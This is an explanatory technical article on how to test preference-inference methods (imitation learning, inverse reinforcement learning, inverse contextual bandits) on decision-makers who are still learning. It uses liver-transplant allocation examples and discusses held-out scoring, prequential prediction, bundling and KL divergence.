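# Testing preference-inference methods on simulated agents when behaviour changes over time

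## What do these methods infer, and what should a test of them show?

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning are statistical methods that use a record of someone's choices to infer how that person decides and what they value. Robotics engineers use them to teach machines from demonstrations, economists use closely related methods to estimate what consumers want, and medical researchers use them to describe how clinicians decide. Researchers usually test such a method by hiding some of the recorded choices and seeing how well it predicts them. This test works less well when the decision-maker was still learning and left only one record. Researchers can instead have computer programs with known rules decide the same real cases, then compare the method's estimates with those rules. How useful this comparison is depends on what the method was meant to estimate.

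A transplant centre repeatedly has to choose which patient on a waiting list receives a donated liver. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) studied this decision using American records of patients who registered for a liver between 1995 and 2020. Each pairing of organ and patient was described by eight features, including the patient's age, any blood-group mismatch, and laboratory values such as creatinine and bilirubin. The context is all the information that describes one decision, which here means the features of the organ and of every candidate. The action is the patient chosen. The action distribution is the set of probabilities with which the centre would pick each candidate in that context at that time. A policy is the rule that assigns an action distribution to every possible context.

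Real organ allocation is more complicated than this. *Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) models a different step, in which the clinician accepts or declines an organ offered to a patient. The action is that decision, and the same definitions apply.

The centre's choices are described with probabilities even though it has reasons for them. In the standard theory, a decision-maker who knows the rewards has one best action in almost every situation and takes it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists reconcile this theory with the varied choices in their data by assuming that the decision-maker sees things the researcher does not. For example, a surgeon may know that a candidate has a fever this morning. The action distribution can therefore reflect either real wavering or gaps in the observer's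 information, and the record alone will often not show which.

### Copying choices, explaining them, and following them as they change

Imitation methods are meant to reproduce the centre's choices. The simplest, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to predict the recorded action in each context as accurately as possible. It does not infer why the centre chose those actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would explain the observed choices. A reward here is a number attached to each option, and it is commonly assumed to be a weighted sum of the option's features. Under that assumption, finding the reward means finding the weights, together called the reward parameter. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly by studying an expert's routes. Behaviour cloning might teach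 it to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never reached. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer that the expert prefers high speed limits and few stop signs, which also applies to unfamiliar streets. Rawat and Rust describe a similar model of route preferences, which its developers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips and which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. However, several different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well.

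Both approaches usually assume that the decision-maker follows one policy throughout. Hüyük and colleagues wanted to know how the policy had changed. Suppose a new guideline tells centres to give more weight to two features they had neglected. A health authority would want to know whether both features gained weight in practice, or only one, and when. To answer this, the observer (the researcher or method looking at the choices) must estimate the weights the centre was acting on at each moment, whether or not they were good ones. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) calls such an account descriptive, and contrasts it with a normative standard of ideal behaviour and with prescriptive advice for moving people closer to that ideal.

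### A decision-maker who is still learning

The weights can change because the centre learns from results. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed person already knows what the actions are worth and only occasionally makes mistakes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops that assumption and poses the problem of inferring a reward from the choices of someone who is still learning what the actions are worth. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it.

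A contextual bandit adds information about the options before each choice. At the transplant centre, this context arrives with each organ. The centre holds a belief about the reward parameter, which is a probability distribution over possible weights, and uses it to pick a patient. It then receives a reward, some internal measure of how well things went, and updates the belief. In the version that Hüyük and colleagues use, the reward is the weighted sum of the chosen patient's features plus random noise, so a surprisingly good result tends to raise the estimated weights on the features that patient scored highly on. The centre gets no reward from the patients it passed over, which gives it some reason to try an uncertain option to learn from it.

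The model also requires that contexts arrive independently of past choices, so the centre does not need to plan for how its decisions affect later cases. This assumption is reasonable for the organs but is an approximation for the waiting list, since a patient who receives a liver leaves the list.

The observer sees the contexts and the actions, but not the rewards or the beliefs. The inverse contextual bandit problem is to recover the reward parameter of the environment and the belief trajectory, which is the decision-maker's beliefs at every time step. The missing rewards make this hard. If the observer knew the starting belief, the rule for revising beliefs and every reward, it could replay the centre's learning step by step. Chan and colleagues ease the difficulty by including each patient's survival time in the data and treating it as the result the centre learned from. Hüyük and colleagues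 chose not to, arguing that this would need strong assumptions about how a death or a survival changes a belief.

Researchers disagree about whether to infer the true reward or the learner's beliefs about it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, aim to infer the true reward. Their example is a film recommender whose user is still discovering which genres they enjoy, and which should serve the tastes the user will turn out to have. *IBCB* (2024) aims to infer both the policy and the true reward of an expert who updates only between batches of decisions. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, aim to infer the beliefs, and argue that without further information these are the only reward-related quantities that a learner's actions can reveal. Beliefs are the right target anyway for an auditor asking what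 the centre was acting on. The argument matters for anyone who wants the true reward, because if a centre learned the wrong lesson and stuck to it, its choices will reflect that mistake. Inferring the true reward from those choices requires an extra assumption about how the centre learns.

### From weights to probabilities

To connect beliefs with choices, an observer needs a choice rule. The most common is the softmax rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(alpha times its reward):

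$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, r_a)}{\sum_b \exp(\alpha\, r_b)}$$

Here $r_a$ is the reward of option $a$, the sum runs over all available options, and alpha sets how reliably the agent chooses the better option. At alpha = 0 every option is equally likely, and as alpha grows the agent becomes more and more likely to choose the one with the highest reward. Economists call this formula the multinomial logit. They derive it by assuming that people always choose their best option, but that part of each option's reward is random and hidden from the researcher. Other authors call a decision-maker who follows the formula Boltzmann-rational.

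According to Hüyük and colleagues, waiting time was the dominant consideration in liver allocation until 2002, when it became possible to use the MELD score, which rates how sick a patient is using laboratory values. In an invented example based on this change, a centre at first puts a weight of 0.1 on severity of illness and 0.6 on waiting time, and some years later has swapped the two. Alpha is 10, and the three candidates are the same on both occasions.

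| Patient | Severity | Waiting time | Reward, early | Probability, early | Reward, late | Probability, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 4% | 0.51 | 81% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 6% | 0.34 | 15% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 90% | 0.21 | 4% |

Patient A's late reward, for instance, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.51. The centre has two very different action distributions for the same context, which is what non-stationary behaviour means. With alpha at 20, Patient A's late probability would be 97%, so moderate differences in reward can produce nearly certain choices. The example also assumes that the centre is sure of its weights. In Hüyük and colleagues' model, a centre that is unsure draws one set of weights from its belief for each decision, so its action distribution is the average of the softmax probabilities over all the weights it might draw.

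### Four things a test could check

Suppose that on the later occasion the centre gives the liver to Patient A. A researcher who wants to know whether a method has understood the centre could compare its output with any of these:

- the action taken, which is Patient A;
- the action distribution, which is 81%, 15% and 4%;
- the belief trajectory, meaning the path by which the centre's weights moved from 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.1;
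- the reward parameter of the environment, meaning the weights that results really follow, which might be 0.7 and 0, and which the centre may never arrive at.

Real data show only the action. Each choice is a single draw from the action distribution, so once Patient A has the liver, the data don't show whether the chance of choosing Patient A was 81% or 51%. The centre will hardly ever face the same three patients and the same organ again, and if it did, its weights might have changed. Hospital records don't contain beliefs either, which Chan and colleagues give as the reason this kind of work relies on simulation for validation. Records do contain survival times, but survival can stand in for the reward only if we assume it was the centre's goal. The records also never show how a patient who was passed over would have fared with that organ.

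A method can do well on one of these targets and badly on another, so theoretical work tends to score them separately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use one measure for the distance between the expert's behaviour and the imitator's, and another for the error in the reward parameter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a set of measures that differ in strictness. The weakest tests only whether the estimated reward picks out a best action that also does well under the true reward, a stronger one compares the action distributions that the two rewards imply, and the strongest compares the reward values themselves. All these measures require knowing the true answer, which is available in a proof or a simulation but very hard to obtain in a hospital.

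### Matching actions on withheld decisions

With real data, researchers can observe only the decision-maker's actions, so they score a method by how well it predicts those actions. This is called action matching, and it is normally done on held-out data, which are observations the researcher does not use to fit the method.

If a centre never changes its policy, the researcher can withhold a random subset of its decisions, such as a fifth, and fit the method to the rest. For each withheld decision, the researcher gives the method the context and compares the action distribution it returns with what the centre did. This test is fair because the fitted and withheld decisions come from the same policy. If contexts also keep arriving from the same population, the average score on the withheld decisions estimates how well the method would predict the centre's next decisions.

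Three scores are common. Accuracy is the share of withheld decisions in which the centre took the option the method rated most probable. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, applies to yes-or-no decisions. It is the chance that a randomly picked "yes" case received a higher predicted probability of "yes" than a randomly picked "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to the action taken, averaged over the withheld decisions.

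A method that gives Patient A a 51% chance of getting the liver is as accurate as one that gives 81%, since both name Patient A as the favourite. Log loss distinguishes them, with penalties of 0.67 and 0.21 (in natural logarithms) when Patient A gets the liver. Accuracy also has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the method, because someone who knew the centre's late action distribution perfectly would still name the wrong patient in 19% of such cases.

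Of the three, log loss comes closest to testing the action distribution. The true probabilities have the lowest expected log loss, and any other estimate's expected loss is higher by its KL divergence from the truth, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. So for a stationary decision-maker, log loss on enough withheld actions can rank competing estimates of the action distribution, even though that distribution is never observed.

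Predicting withheld decisions cannot test the weights behind the distribution. Chan and colleagues used behaviour-cloning models to predict withheld decisions on liver offers. A simple linear model and a deep neural network had nearly the same AUC (0.798 and 0.803), although they give very different accounts of how a centre decides.

All of this assumes that the policy does not change. If the centre was learning and there is only one record of it, each withheld decision is also evidence of how its beliefs changed, so removing it can distort the estimate being tested.

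## Why not hold back some of the decisions for testing?

Hüyük and colleagues write that scoring a method on held-out decisions is "impossible" when the decision-maker is changing and the data are real. Their method infers the beliefs at each time step from the decisions at all time steps. They argue that if a researcher withholds some decisions, the method will infer the wrong belief trajectory, and any score on the withheld decisions will apply to that trajectory.

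Holding back decisions for testing poses a real problem, but calling it "impossible" is too strong. At least three ways of withholding decisions leave the inference sound, and another paper co-authored by van der Schaar in the same year reported held-out scores on real transplant decisions. However, withheld decisions can't be used to check the estimate an auditor would most like to use, the one made in hindsight from the complete record.

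### How one missing decision changes later beliefs

The argument has most force against the first of Hüyük and colleagues' two algorithms, Bayesian ICB (for "inverse contextual bandits"), which assumes that the centre learns by Bayes' rule. Before decision $t$, the centre's belief is a normal distribution over the weights with mean $m_t$ and precision $\Lambda_t$, the inverse of the covariance, which grows as the centre becomes more certain. It gives the organ to a patient whose features form the vector $z_t$, receives the reward $r_t$, and revises the belief:

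$$\Lambda_{t+1} = \Lambda_t + \frac{z_t z_t^{\top}}{\sigma^2}$$

$$\Lambda_{t+1}\, m_{t+1} = \Lambda_t\, m_t + \frac{r_t z_t}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the rewards. Applying the update repeatedly from the first decision gives

$$m_t = \Lambda_t^{-1}\left(\Lambda_1 m_1 + \sum_{s<t} \frac{r_s z_s}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

so the belief before decision $t$ depends on every earlier choice and every earlier reward.

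Suppose a centre makes ten decisions, each between a sicker patient (severity 1) and a healthier one (severity 0), and is learning one weight, on severity. The weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The mean weight is the sum of the rewards from the sicker patients the centre has chosen so far, divided by one more than the number of those patients. The centre learns nothing about severity when it chooses the healthier patient.

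| Decision | Patient chosen | Reward | Mean weight before the decision | Same, with decision 4 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sicker | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Healthier | (no effect) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Sicker | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Sicker | 2.2 | 0.20 | (deleted) |
| 5 | Healthier | (no effect) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Sicker | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 7 | Sicker | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 8 | Sicker | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
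| 9 | Sicker | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 10 | Sicker | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

At decision 4 the sicker patient does unexpectedly well, and the mean weight jumps from 0.20 to 0.70. If a researcher deletes that decision and replays the rest, the beliefs at the six later decisions are all wrong, and the mean weight reaches only 0.49 by decision 10.

This error comes from treating decision 4 as if it had never happened. The researcher could instead leave the organ and its candidates in the record and mark the choice as unknown. The centre might have chosen the sicker patient and learned something, or chosen the healthier one and learned nothing, and the method would have to allow for both. Bayesian ICB already handles unseen rewards by repeatedly drawing plausible values for them and averaging over the draws, and it could treat an unseen choice the same way. The resulting trajectory would be less certain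 than the one from the full record, but it would be a correct inference from less information, provided the model of learning is right.

### Predicting each decision from the earlier ones

The researcher can also predict each decision from all the earlier ones, which leaves no gaps in the history, so the objection about missing decisions does not apply. To predict decision 5, they fit the method to decisions 1 to 4, supply the context of decision 5, and record the probability the method gives to the choice the centre made. They then add decision 5 to the data and predict decision 6.

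Statisticians call this prequential scoring, a contraction of "predictive" and "sequential". Write $x_t$ for the context of decision $t$ and $a_t$ for the choice made. If contexts arrive independently of past choices, the rules of probability give

$$\log P(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\, x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The left-hand side is the log probability that the method gives to the whole series of choices before seeing any of them, and the total log loss of the one-step predictions is its negative. Log loss is useful here for the same reason as it was for a stationary decision-maker. Once the history is fixed, the next action is a draw from the centre's current action distribution, so no forecast can have a lower expected loss than that distribution. An observer who can't see the rewards will usually have a higher expected loss, but can still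 find out which of two methods comes closer to the minimum.

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, recommend this kind of test whenever the aim is to predict the future from the past. The exact version requires refitting the model many times, which takes a lot of computation for methods that rely on long random simulations, and they propose an approximation that needs fewer refits. Economists have also used prediction to test models of advertisers learning to bid in repeated search auctions, using data on real bids.

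One-step prediction only tests forecasts, so a method can score badly even if it describes the past well. Early forecasts rest on very few decisions, often from the period when a learner changes fastest. Sudden changes also lower the score. If a new guideline takes effect just before decision 1,001, a method fitted to the first 1,000 decisions will keep predicting the old behaviour for a while, but with the complete record it might date the change almost exactly.

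### Withholding scattered decisions

Hüyük and colleagues' second algorithm, Nonparametric Bayesian ICB, makes no assumption about how the centre learns. It treats the mean weights $\beta_t$ as a random walk, in which the change from one decision to the next is a random draw centred on zero. Large jumps are improbable, so the prior favours smooth trajectories. The posterior probability of a trajectory is then

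$$P(\beta_1,\dots,\beta_T \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\beta_1,\dots,\beta_T)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid x_t, \beta_t)$$

Each decision contributes one factor to the product, so withholding a decision removes only that factor. The prior still ties the belief at that moment to the beliefs just before and after it. If we knew those two beliefs exactly, our best guess for the one between them would be their midpoint, with half the variance of a single step.

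With Hüyük and colleagues' settings, each weight typically moves by about 0.007 per decision, so a gap of one decision would add about 0.005 of uncertainty. That is tiny compared with the movement of about 0.35 that the same prior allows over 2,500 decisions. The claim that withholding decisions makes the trajectory incorrect is therefore weak for this algorithm.

Their own analysis of the real records gives another reason to doubt it. After they excluded patients with missing data and made other exclusions, 31,059 transplants remained, each from a different donor. They fitted the algorithm to a random sample of 2,500, so the trajectory they report already leaves out 92% of the eligible decisions, and they still reasonably treat it as informative. The other 28,559 decisions could have served as a test set. For each one, a researcher could take the trajectory's estimated weights for that date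 and score the probability those weights give to the patient who received the organ.

Such a test would distinguish methods that follow the change from those that miss it. In the earlier invented example, Patient A's chance of getting the liver was 4% in the early period and 81% in the late one. Suppose that the same three candidates come up equally often in both periods. A method that assumes a constant policy would estimate 42.5%, and Patient A would get the liver in about 42.5% of the withheld decisions, so the method would look well calibrated despite being wrong in both periods. Log loss would reveal the error, because the constant method's expected loss in predicting whether Patient A gets the liver is 0.68, compared with 0.33 for a method with the right probability in each period.

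Omitting a decision still shifts the estimates slightly, and cognitive scientists use this shift. *Leave-One-Trial-Out, LOTO, a general approach to link single-trial parameters of cognitive models* describes how to fit a model of someone's choices to all the trials, then fit it again with one trial omitted. The difference between the two estimates reflects the parameter's value on the omitted trial, which researchers can then compare with brain signals from that trial. If the estimate is a simple average over 500 trials, omitting a trial whose value is 1 higher than the average of the rest lowers the estimate by 1/500. The shift that Hüyük and colleagues worry about is usually about this size when a method pools many decisions.

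The more serious difficulty is that filling a gap is easier than forecasting. Bürkner and colleagues warn that leaving out one observation at a time overstates forecasting ability, because later observations help to predict the missing one. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) demonstrates the problem on a simulated series of 2,000 points, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In such a series, estimating a missing value from the values on either side has a typical error of 0.74, compared with 1.0 for forecasting one step ahead and 2.1 for forecasting ten steps ahead. The paper proposes leaving out groups of neighbouring points, chosen so that the test is as hard as the real prediction task.

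An audit of past behaviour can legitimately use later decisions, so the easier test may be the right one. To measure how well the method performs over long gaps, a researcher can withhold blocks of consecutive decisions. With the random-walk settings above, the uncertainty in the middle of a block of 99 missing decisions would be about 0.035 per weight, seven times the uncertainty for a single missing decision.

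When a decision-maker really is learning, later decisions can also reveal too much about a withheld one. Suppose the centre in the ten-decision example had a 60% chance of choosing the sicker patient at decision 4, and that half of such choices lead to a striking result that visibly changes what the centre does next. If we see the change, we can be sure that the centre chose the sicker patient. If we don't, the probability that it did falls to 0.3/0.7, or 43%. These are the best predictions with hindsight, and they would score better than the centre's actual action distribution at decision 4. A method that models how choices lead to learning could therefore get an excellent score without estimating the action distribution well. One-step prediction avoids this problem because it never uses later choices.

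### Withholding whole decision-makers

A researcher with records of many centres can keep each record intact and withhold some of the centres. With 100 centres, for example, the researcher could use 80 to estimate what the centres have in common, such as the starting belief, how quickly they learn, and how consistently they choose the better option. The other 20 would then be used to test whether those estimates carry over. The researcher can predict a new centre's whole series of choices from its contexts alone, or step through its record and predict each choice from the earlier ones. The first is difficult because the centre's rewards, which the researcher doesn't see, could have changed its beliefs in many ways.

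Unlike the other two tests, this one checks whether the model of learning generalises, but it gives less direct evidence about any particular centre. If centres learn in different ways, a method could describe the first 80 accurately and still fail on the rest. A method could also succeed for the wrong reason. All American centres started using the MELD score in 2002, so a model that captured only a national change of practice in that year would predict the withheld centres' decisions quite well without capturing how any of them learned. To remove this problem, the researcher would have to withhold the later years from the fit for every centre, because the other centres' records cover the same years as the test centres' records.

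Hüyük and colleagues treat the national record as the work of a single decision-maker, so they could not have used this option without regrouping the data. Animal experiments offer more decision-makers. In *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning*, Calvano, Mohr and colleagues (2026) trained twenty gerbils to go to one food trough when a noise pulsed 4 times a second and to another when it pulsed 12 times. Ten had hearing loss from earlier exposure to loud noise. The researchers modelled each choice with three weights, for the sound, the previous choice and a preference for one side, and let the weights follow a random walk from trial to trial. The average weight on the sound rose from 0.45 to 2.16 in the animals with normal hearing and from 0.13 to 1.3 in those with hearing loss.

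Calvano and colleagues fitted one such model to each animal's complete training record, 94,871 choices in all, and found that the estimates closely followed separate fits to each session. That agreement gives some support to the smoothness assumption, but it isn't a held-out test because both sets of fits use the same choices. Their data set is large enough for all the tests described so far. Each animal made about 4,700 choices on average, so withholding one in ten would still leave about 190 per session. With ten animals in each group, a researcher could also withhold whole animals.

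### Held-out scores on real liver offers

Chan and colleagues tested a model of changing behaviour on held-out decisions by clinicians to accept or decline a liver offer. Their model reached an AUC of 0.824, against 0.803 for a deep behaviour-cloning network. Its average precision, which is higher when a method ranks accepted offers near the top, was also better (0.677 against 0.655). A method that assumes clinicians already know the true effect of accepting an organ reached an AUC of 0.553, not much better than guessing.

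The model's design shows how a held-out test can be compatible with learning. The model contains a "memory", a set of numbers that summarises what the centre has experienced so far. The memory at time $t$ depends only on the memory, context, decision and outcome at time $t-1$. A second part of the model turns the memory into weights, and the weights and the new context give the probability of acceptance. The fitted model can therefore predict each decision from the earlier ones.

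Two features of the model complicate testing on held-back decisions. During fitting, a separate network reads the record backwards from the end to decision $t$, so its estimate of the memory uses decision $t$ and everything after it. Only predictions from the forward-looking part of the model can be fair forecasts. The model also uses the patient's survival time as the outcome at the next step, even though it may not be known for years. Chan and colleagues reply that the most informative outcomes are deaths soon after the decision, which the centre would have known about quickly. That makes the early use of outcomes less worrying, but a strict forecasting test would supply only the outcomes known by each date.

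Chan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's ability to change over time. This is plausible, because the model is only linear at any one moment yet clearly beat the constant linear model. But their model also uses past decisions and survival times, which the behaviour-cloning methods do not, so some of the gain may come from that extra information. Giving a behaviour-cloning network the date of each offer would help separate the two explanations. Even so, the result shows that a held-out comparison is feasible with real data, and that a model of changing behaviour can perform best in one.

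### Pooling neighbouring decisions

If behaviour changes slowly, a researcher can treat a short run of decisions as if they came from one policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to follow a program while it learns. Its method, bundle behaviour cloning, groups consecutive trajectories (complete attempts at a task) into bundles and fits one policy to each bundle. Larger bundles reduce random noise but mix in behaviour from further away in time.

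Suppose a centre's probability of accepting a certain kind of offer starts at 30% and rises by one percentage point with each decision. A researcher estimates the starting probability from the share of offers accepted in the first few decisions.

| Decisions pooled | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
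| 50 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best of these sizes is 15. A group of 50 decisions leaves little random error, but its average acceptance rate is far above the starting probability. Centring the group on the decision of interest would remove the bias from a steady drift, although a sudden change would still cause bias.

Sivakumar and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. They assume that consecutive policies never differ by more than $\epsilon$, measured by the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions. Within a bundle of $B$ trajectories, the policy can then change by at most $D = (B-1)\epsilon$. If each trajectory has $T$ steps, the expected squared error in estimating the first policy in a bundle is, with high probability, at most

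$$\frac{4}{BT}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} + 2D^2 + \frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

The first term is the noise, which shrinks as the bundle grows. It also depends on $|\Pi|$, the number of policies considered, and on $\delta$, which sets how often the bound may fail. The other two terms are bias and grow with the bundle. The last term appears because a program that changes its policy also changes which situations it meets. It disappears for organ offers that arrive regardless of past choices. The discount factor $\gamma$ measures how much the program values later rewards. If $\epsilon$ is large, bundling can do worse than fitting a policy to a single trajectory.

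Their experiment used a program that learned to cross a 7-by-7 grid over 5,000 attempts of 15 steps each. They fitted each policy to a bundle of 15 attempts, or 225 moves, and used the changes between successive policies to infer the program's reward. A new policy trained on that inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The theorem can't explain this success. With their discount factor of 0.999, the last term of the bound alone is about 56,000 times $\epsilon$, while the quantity being bounded can never exceed 1. For the bound to be informative, the policy could change by no more than about 0.09 over all 5,000 attempts, which is too little for an untrained program to learn to reach the goal. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to expect that a best bundle size exists than as a way to calculate it.

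Pooling can also mean keeping only the end of the record. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, want to recover the best policy from a learner's choices, and have no interest in the path the learner took. They discard an initial "burn-in" period, when the learner is still exploring, and imitate the remaining choices, a method they call suffix imitation. If $N$ is the length of the record, $T$ the length of the burn-in and $L = N - T$ the number of decisions kept, their bound on the reward lost by following the recovered policy is roughly proportional to

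$$\frac{1}{1-2\eta(T)}\sqrt{\frac{\log L}{L}}$$

where $\eta(T)$ is the highest probability, after the burn-in, that the learner picks an option other than the best one. A longer burn-in lowers $\eta$. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the first factor drops from 5 to 1.25. But a longer burn-in also leaves fewer decisions to learn from.

The tests used simulated learners that chose among 200 options with 50 features each, for up to 10,000 rounds. The observer's error was high when it discarded no decisions, fell as it discarded more of the early ones, and rose again when too little data remained. A simple rule, discarding the first $N^{0.9}$ decisions, removes about 4,000 out of 10,000. It did poorly on short records but clearly beat imitation of the full record on long ones. The best burn-in made the observer about as accurate as the learner, but finding it required knowing the true weights.

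The theory requires the learner to be right more than half the time in every context. That is hard to guarantee when options are nearly tied, and near-ties are bound to occur when features vary continuously, as they do in these simulations and in real patients. The theory also requires the learner to end up with the right answer, but a transplant centre that settled on a mistaken rule would be just as easy to imitate as one that settled on the right rule.

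Since the best option is unknown in real logs, Kong and colleagues suggest checking whether a learner's choices become more predictable. They divided each simulated record into ten periods, fitted a simple choice model to 80% of the decisions in each, and predicted the other 20%. Accuracy rose almost steadily, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between period and accuracy, and was about 10 percentage points higher in the last three periods than in the first three. This method withholds scattered decisions within blocks and needs no model of learning. But each period covers about 1,000 decisions, and the fitted and withheld decisions come from the same mixture of policies, so the test measures how well one policy summarises the period. The rise in accuracy also partly reflects the learner exploring less, which would make its choices easier to predict even if the observer's estimates had not improved.

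A second check used a model trained on the last 30% of each record and compared its choices with the learner's throughout the record. Agreement was 0.21 higher in late periods than in early ones. This is good evidence that the learner's behaviour changed, but weaker evidence that the model predicts late behaviour well, because the late test periods overlap with the decisions used for training.

### The estimate made with all the data

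The held-out tests above all score an estimate made without the withheld decision. An auditor asking what a centre was acting on in March 2004 would want an estimate that uses every decision, including those from that month and later. Checking that estimate against the decisions it was fitted to would be circular. In the extreme case, a method could fit separate weights to each decision, give every observed choice a high probability, and so appear to match the centre almost perfectly. If any one decision were withheld, the method's estimate for that moment would depend only on its prior assumptions.

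For methods that pool many decisions, the estimates with and without a given decision will often be close. In a simple average of 15 decisions, for example, each has a weight of one fifteenth. A researcher can check this by refitting the method without a decision and seeing how far the estimated probabilities at that moment move. If they barely move, a held-out score is decent indirect evidence about the retrospective estimate. If they move a lot, the score evaluates a different estimate, and Hüyük and colleagues' objection is right in that case.

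Even if the researcher holds back some decisions, a real record shows only one action from the agent's action distribution at each moment. With a simulated agent, the researcher knows the probabilities behind every choice, so the method can use the complete record and the researcher can compare its retrospective estimate at each moment with the true distribution.

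## What does the distance between two action distributions measure?

To score a method against a simulated agent, the researcher must measure how far the estimated action distribution is from the true one at each decision. Hüyük and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which they describe as a measure of action matching. The description fits, because KL divergence ranks methods in the same order as their expected log loss on new choices by the same agent. But the result depends heavily on which decisions are included, and the average can be low even when some estimates are badly wrong.

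### The definition, and why its direction matters

For one decision, let $p(a)$ be the true probability of option $a$ and $q(a)$ the method's estimate. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Each term compares the true and estimated probabilities of one option and weights the comparison by how often the decision-maker picks that option. The sum is never negative, although individual terms can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

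Suppose a centre gives an organ to the sicker of two patients with probability 0.7 and to the healthier one with probability 0.3. Estimate A puts these probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2, and estimate B puts them at 0.65 and 0.35. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q_A) = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.8} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 0.028$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q_B) = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.65} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.35} \approx 0.006$$

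*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains these numbers in terms of gambling. Suppose a bookmaker sets odds from estimate A, and a gambler who knows the true probabilities always bets the best share of their money. The KL divergence is then the average growth in the logarithm of the gambler's money per bet. In the long run, the money would grow by about 2.9% per bet against estimate A and about 0.6% against estimate B.

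The KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions can change which estimate counts as closer to the true one. Suppose a centre chooses which of three patients gets an organ, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One method gives the first patient a probability of almost 1, and another gives all three the same probability.

| Estimate | KL(true, estimated) | KL(estimated, true) |
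|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The confident method does much worse when the true distribution comes first, because it gives a 1% chance to a patient the centre picks half the time. When the estimate comes first, the weights are the method's probabilities, so that patient has little effect on the distance and the confident method does slightly better.

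For testing, the true distribution should come first in the KL-distance, so that the average is over the choices the centre would really make. Hüyük and colleagues report a "KL-distance between estimated and ground-truth action distributions" but do not say which comes first. They use it to replace action matching on held-out data, and it can only serve that purpose if the true distribution comes first.

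Even in this direction, equal errors above and below the true probability give different divergences. If the true probability of the likelier option is 0.7, the divergence is 0.028 for an estimate of 0.8 and 0.022 for an estimate of 0.6. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, in general, log loss penalises overconfidence in the likely outcome more than equal underconfidence.

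### The link with log loss

The expected log loss of an estimate is the average of $-\ln q(a)$ over the choices the decision-maker would make. Since $\ln q(a) = \ln p(a) - \ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, it splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p(a)\ln q(a) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a) \;+\; \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true choices, which is the lowest expected log loss any estimate can reach. The second term is the KL divergence. In the two-patient example, the entropy is 0.611, and adding each estimate's KL divergence gives an expected log loss of 0.639 for estimate A and 0.616 for estimate B.

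The entropy depends only on the decision-maker, so it adds the same amount to every method's score. The method with the lowest KL divergence therefore also has the lowest expected log loss. The same holds for averages over many decisions, as long as the decisions are the same for every method.

We use KL because we score predictions with log loss. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) shows that any score that rewards honest probabilities splits in the same way, into an entropy and a discrepancy. For the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the discrepancy in a two-option decision is $(p-q)^2$. A researcher who preferred the Brier score would compare 0.01 for estimate A with 0.0025 for estimate B.

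The "fresh choices" in this argument are hypothetical. They are the choices we would get if we paused a simulated agent at decision 300, with the beliefs it has then and the same candidates, and drew its choice thousands of times without letting it learn from any of them. The method's average log loss on those draws, minus the entropy, would approach the KL divergence. The test does not measure how well the method forecasts, since it scores the estimate only at moments already in the record.

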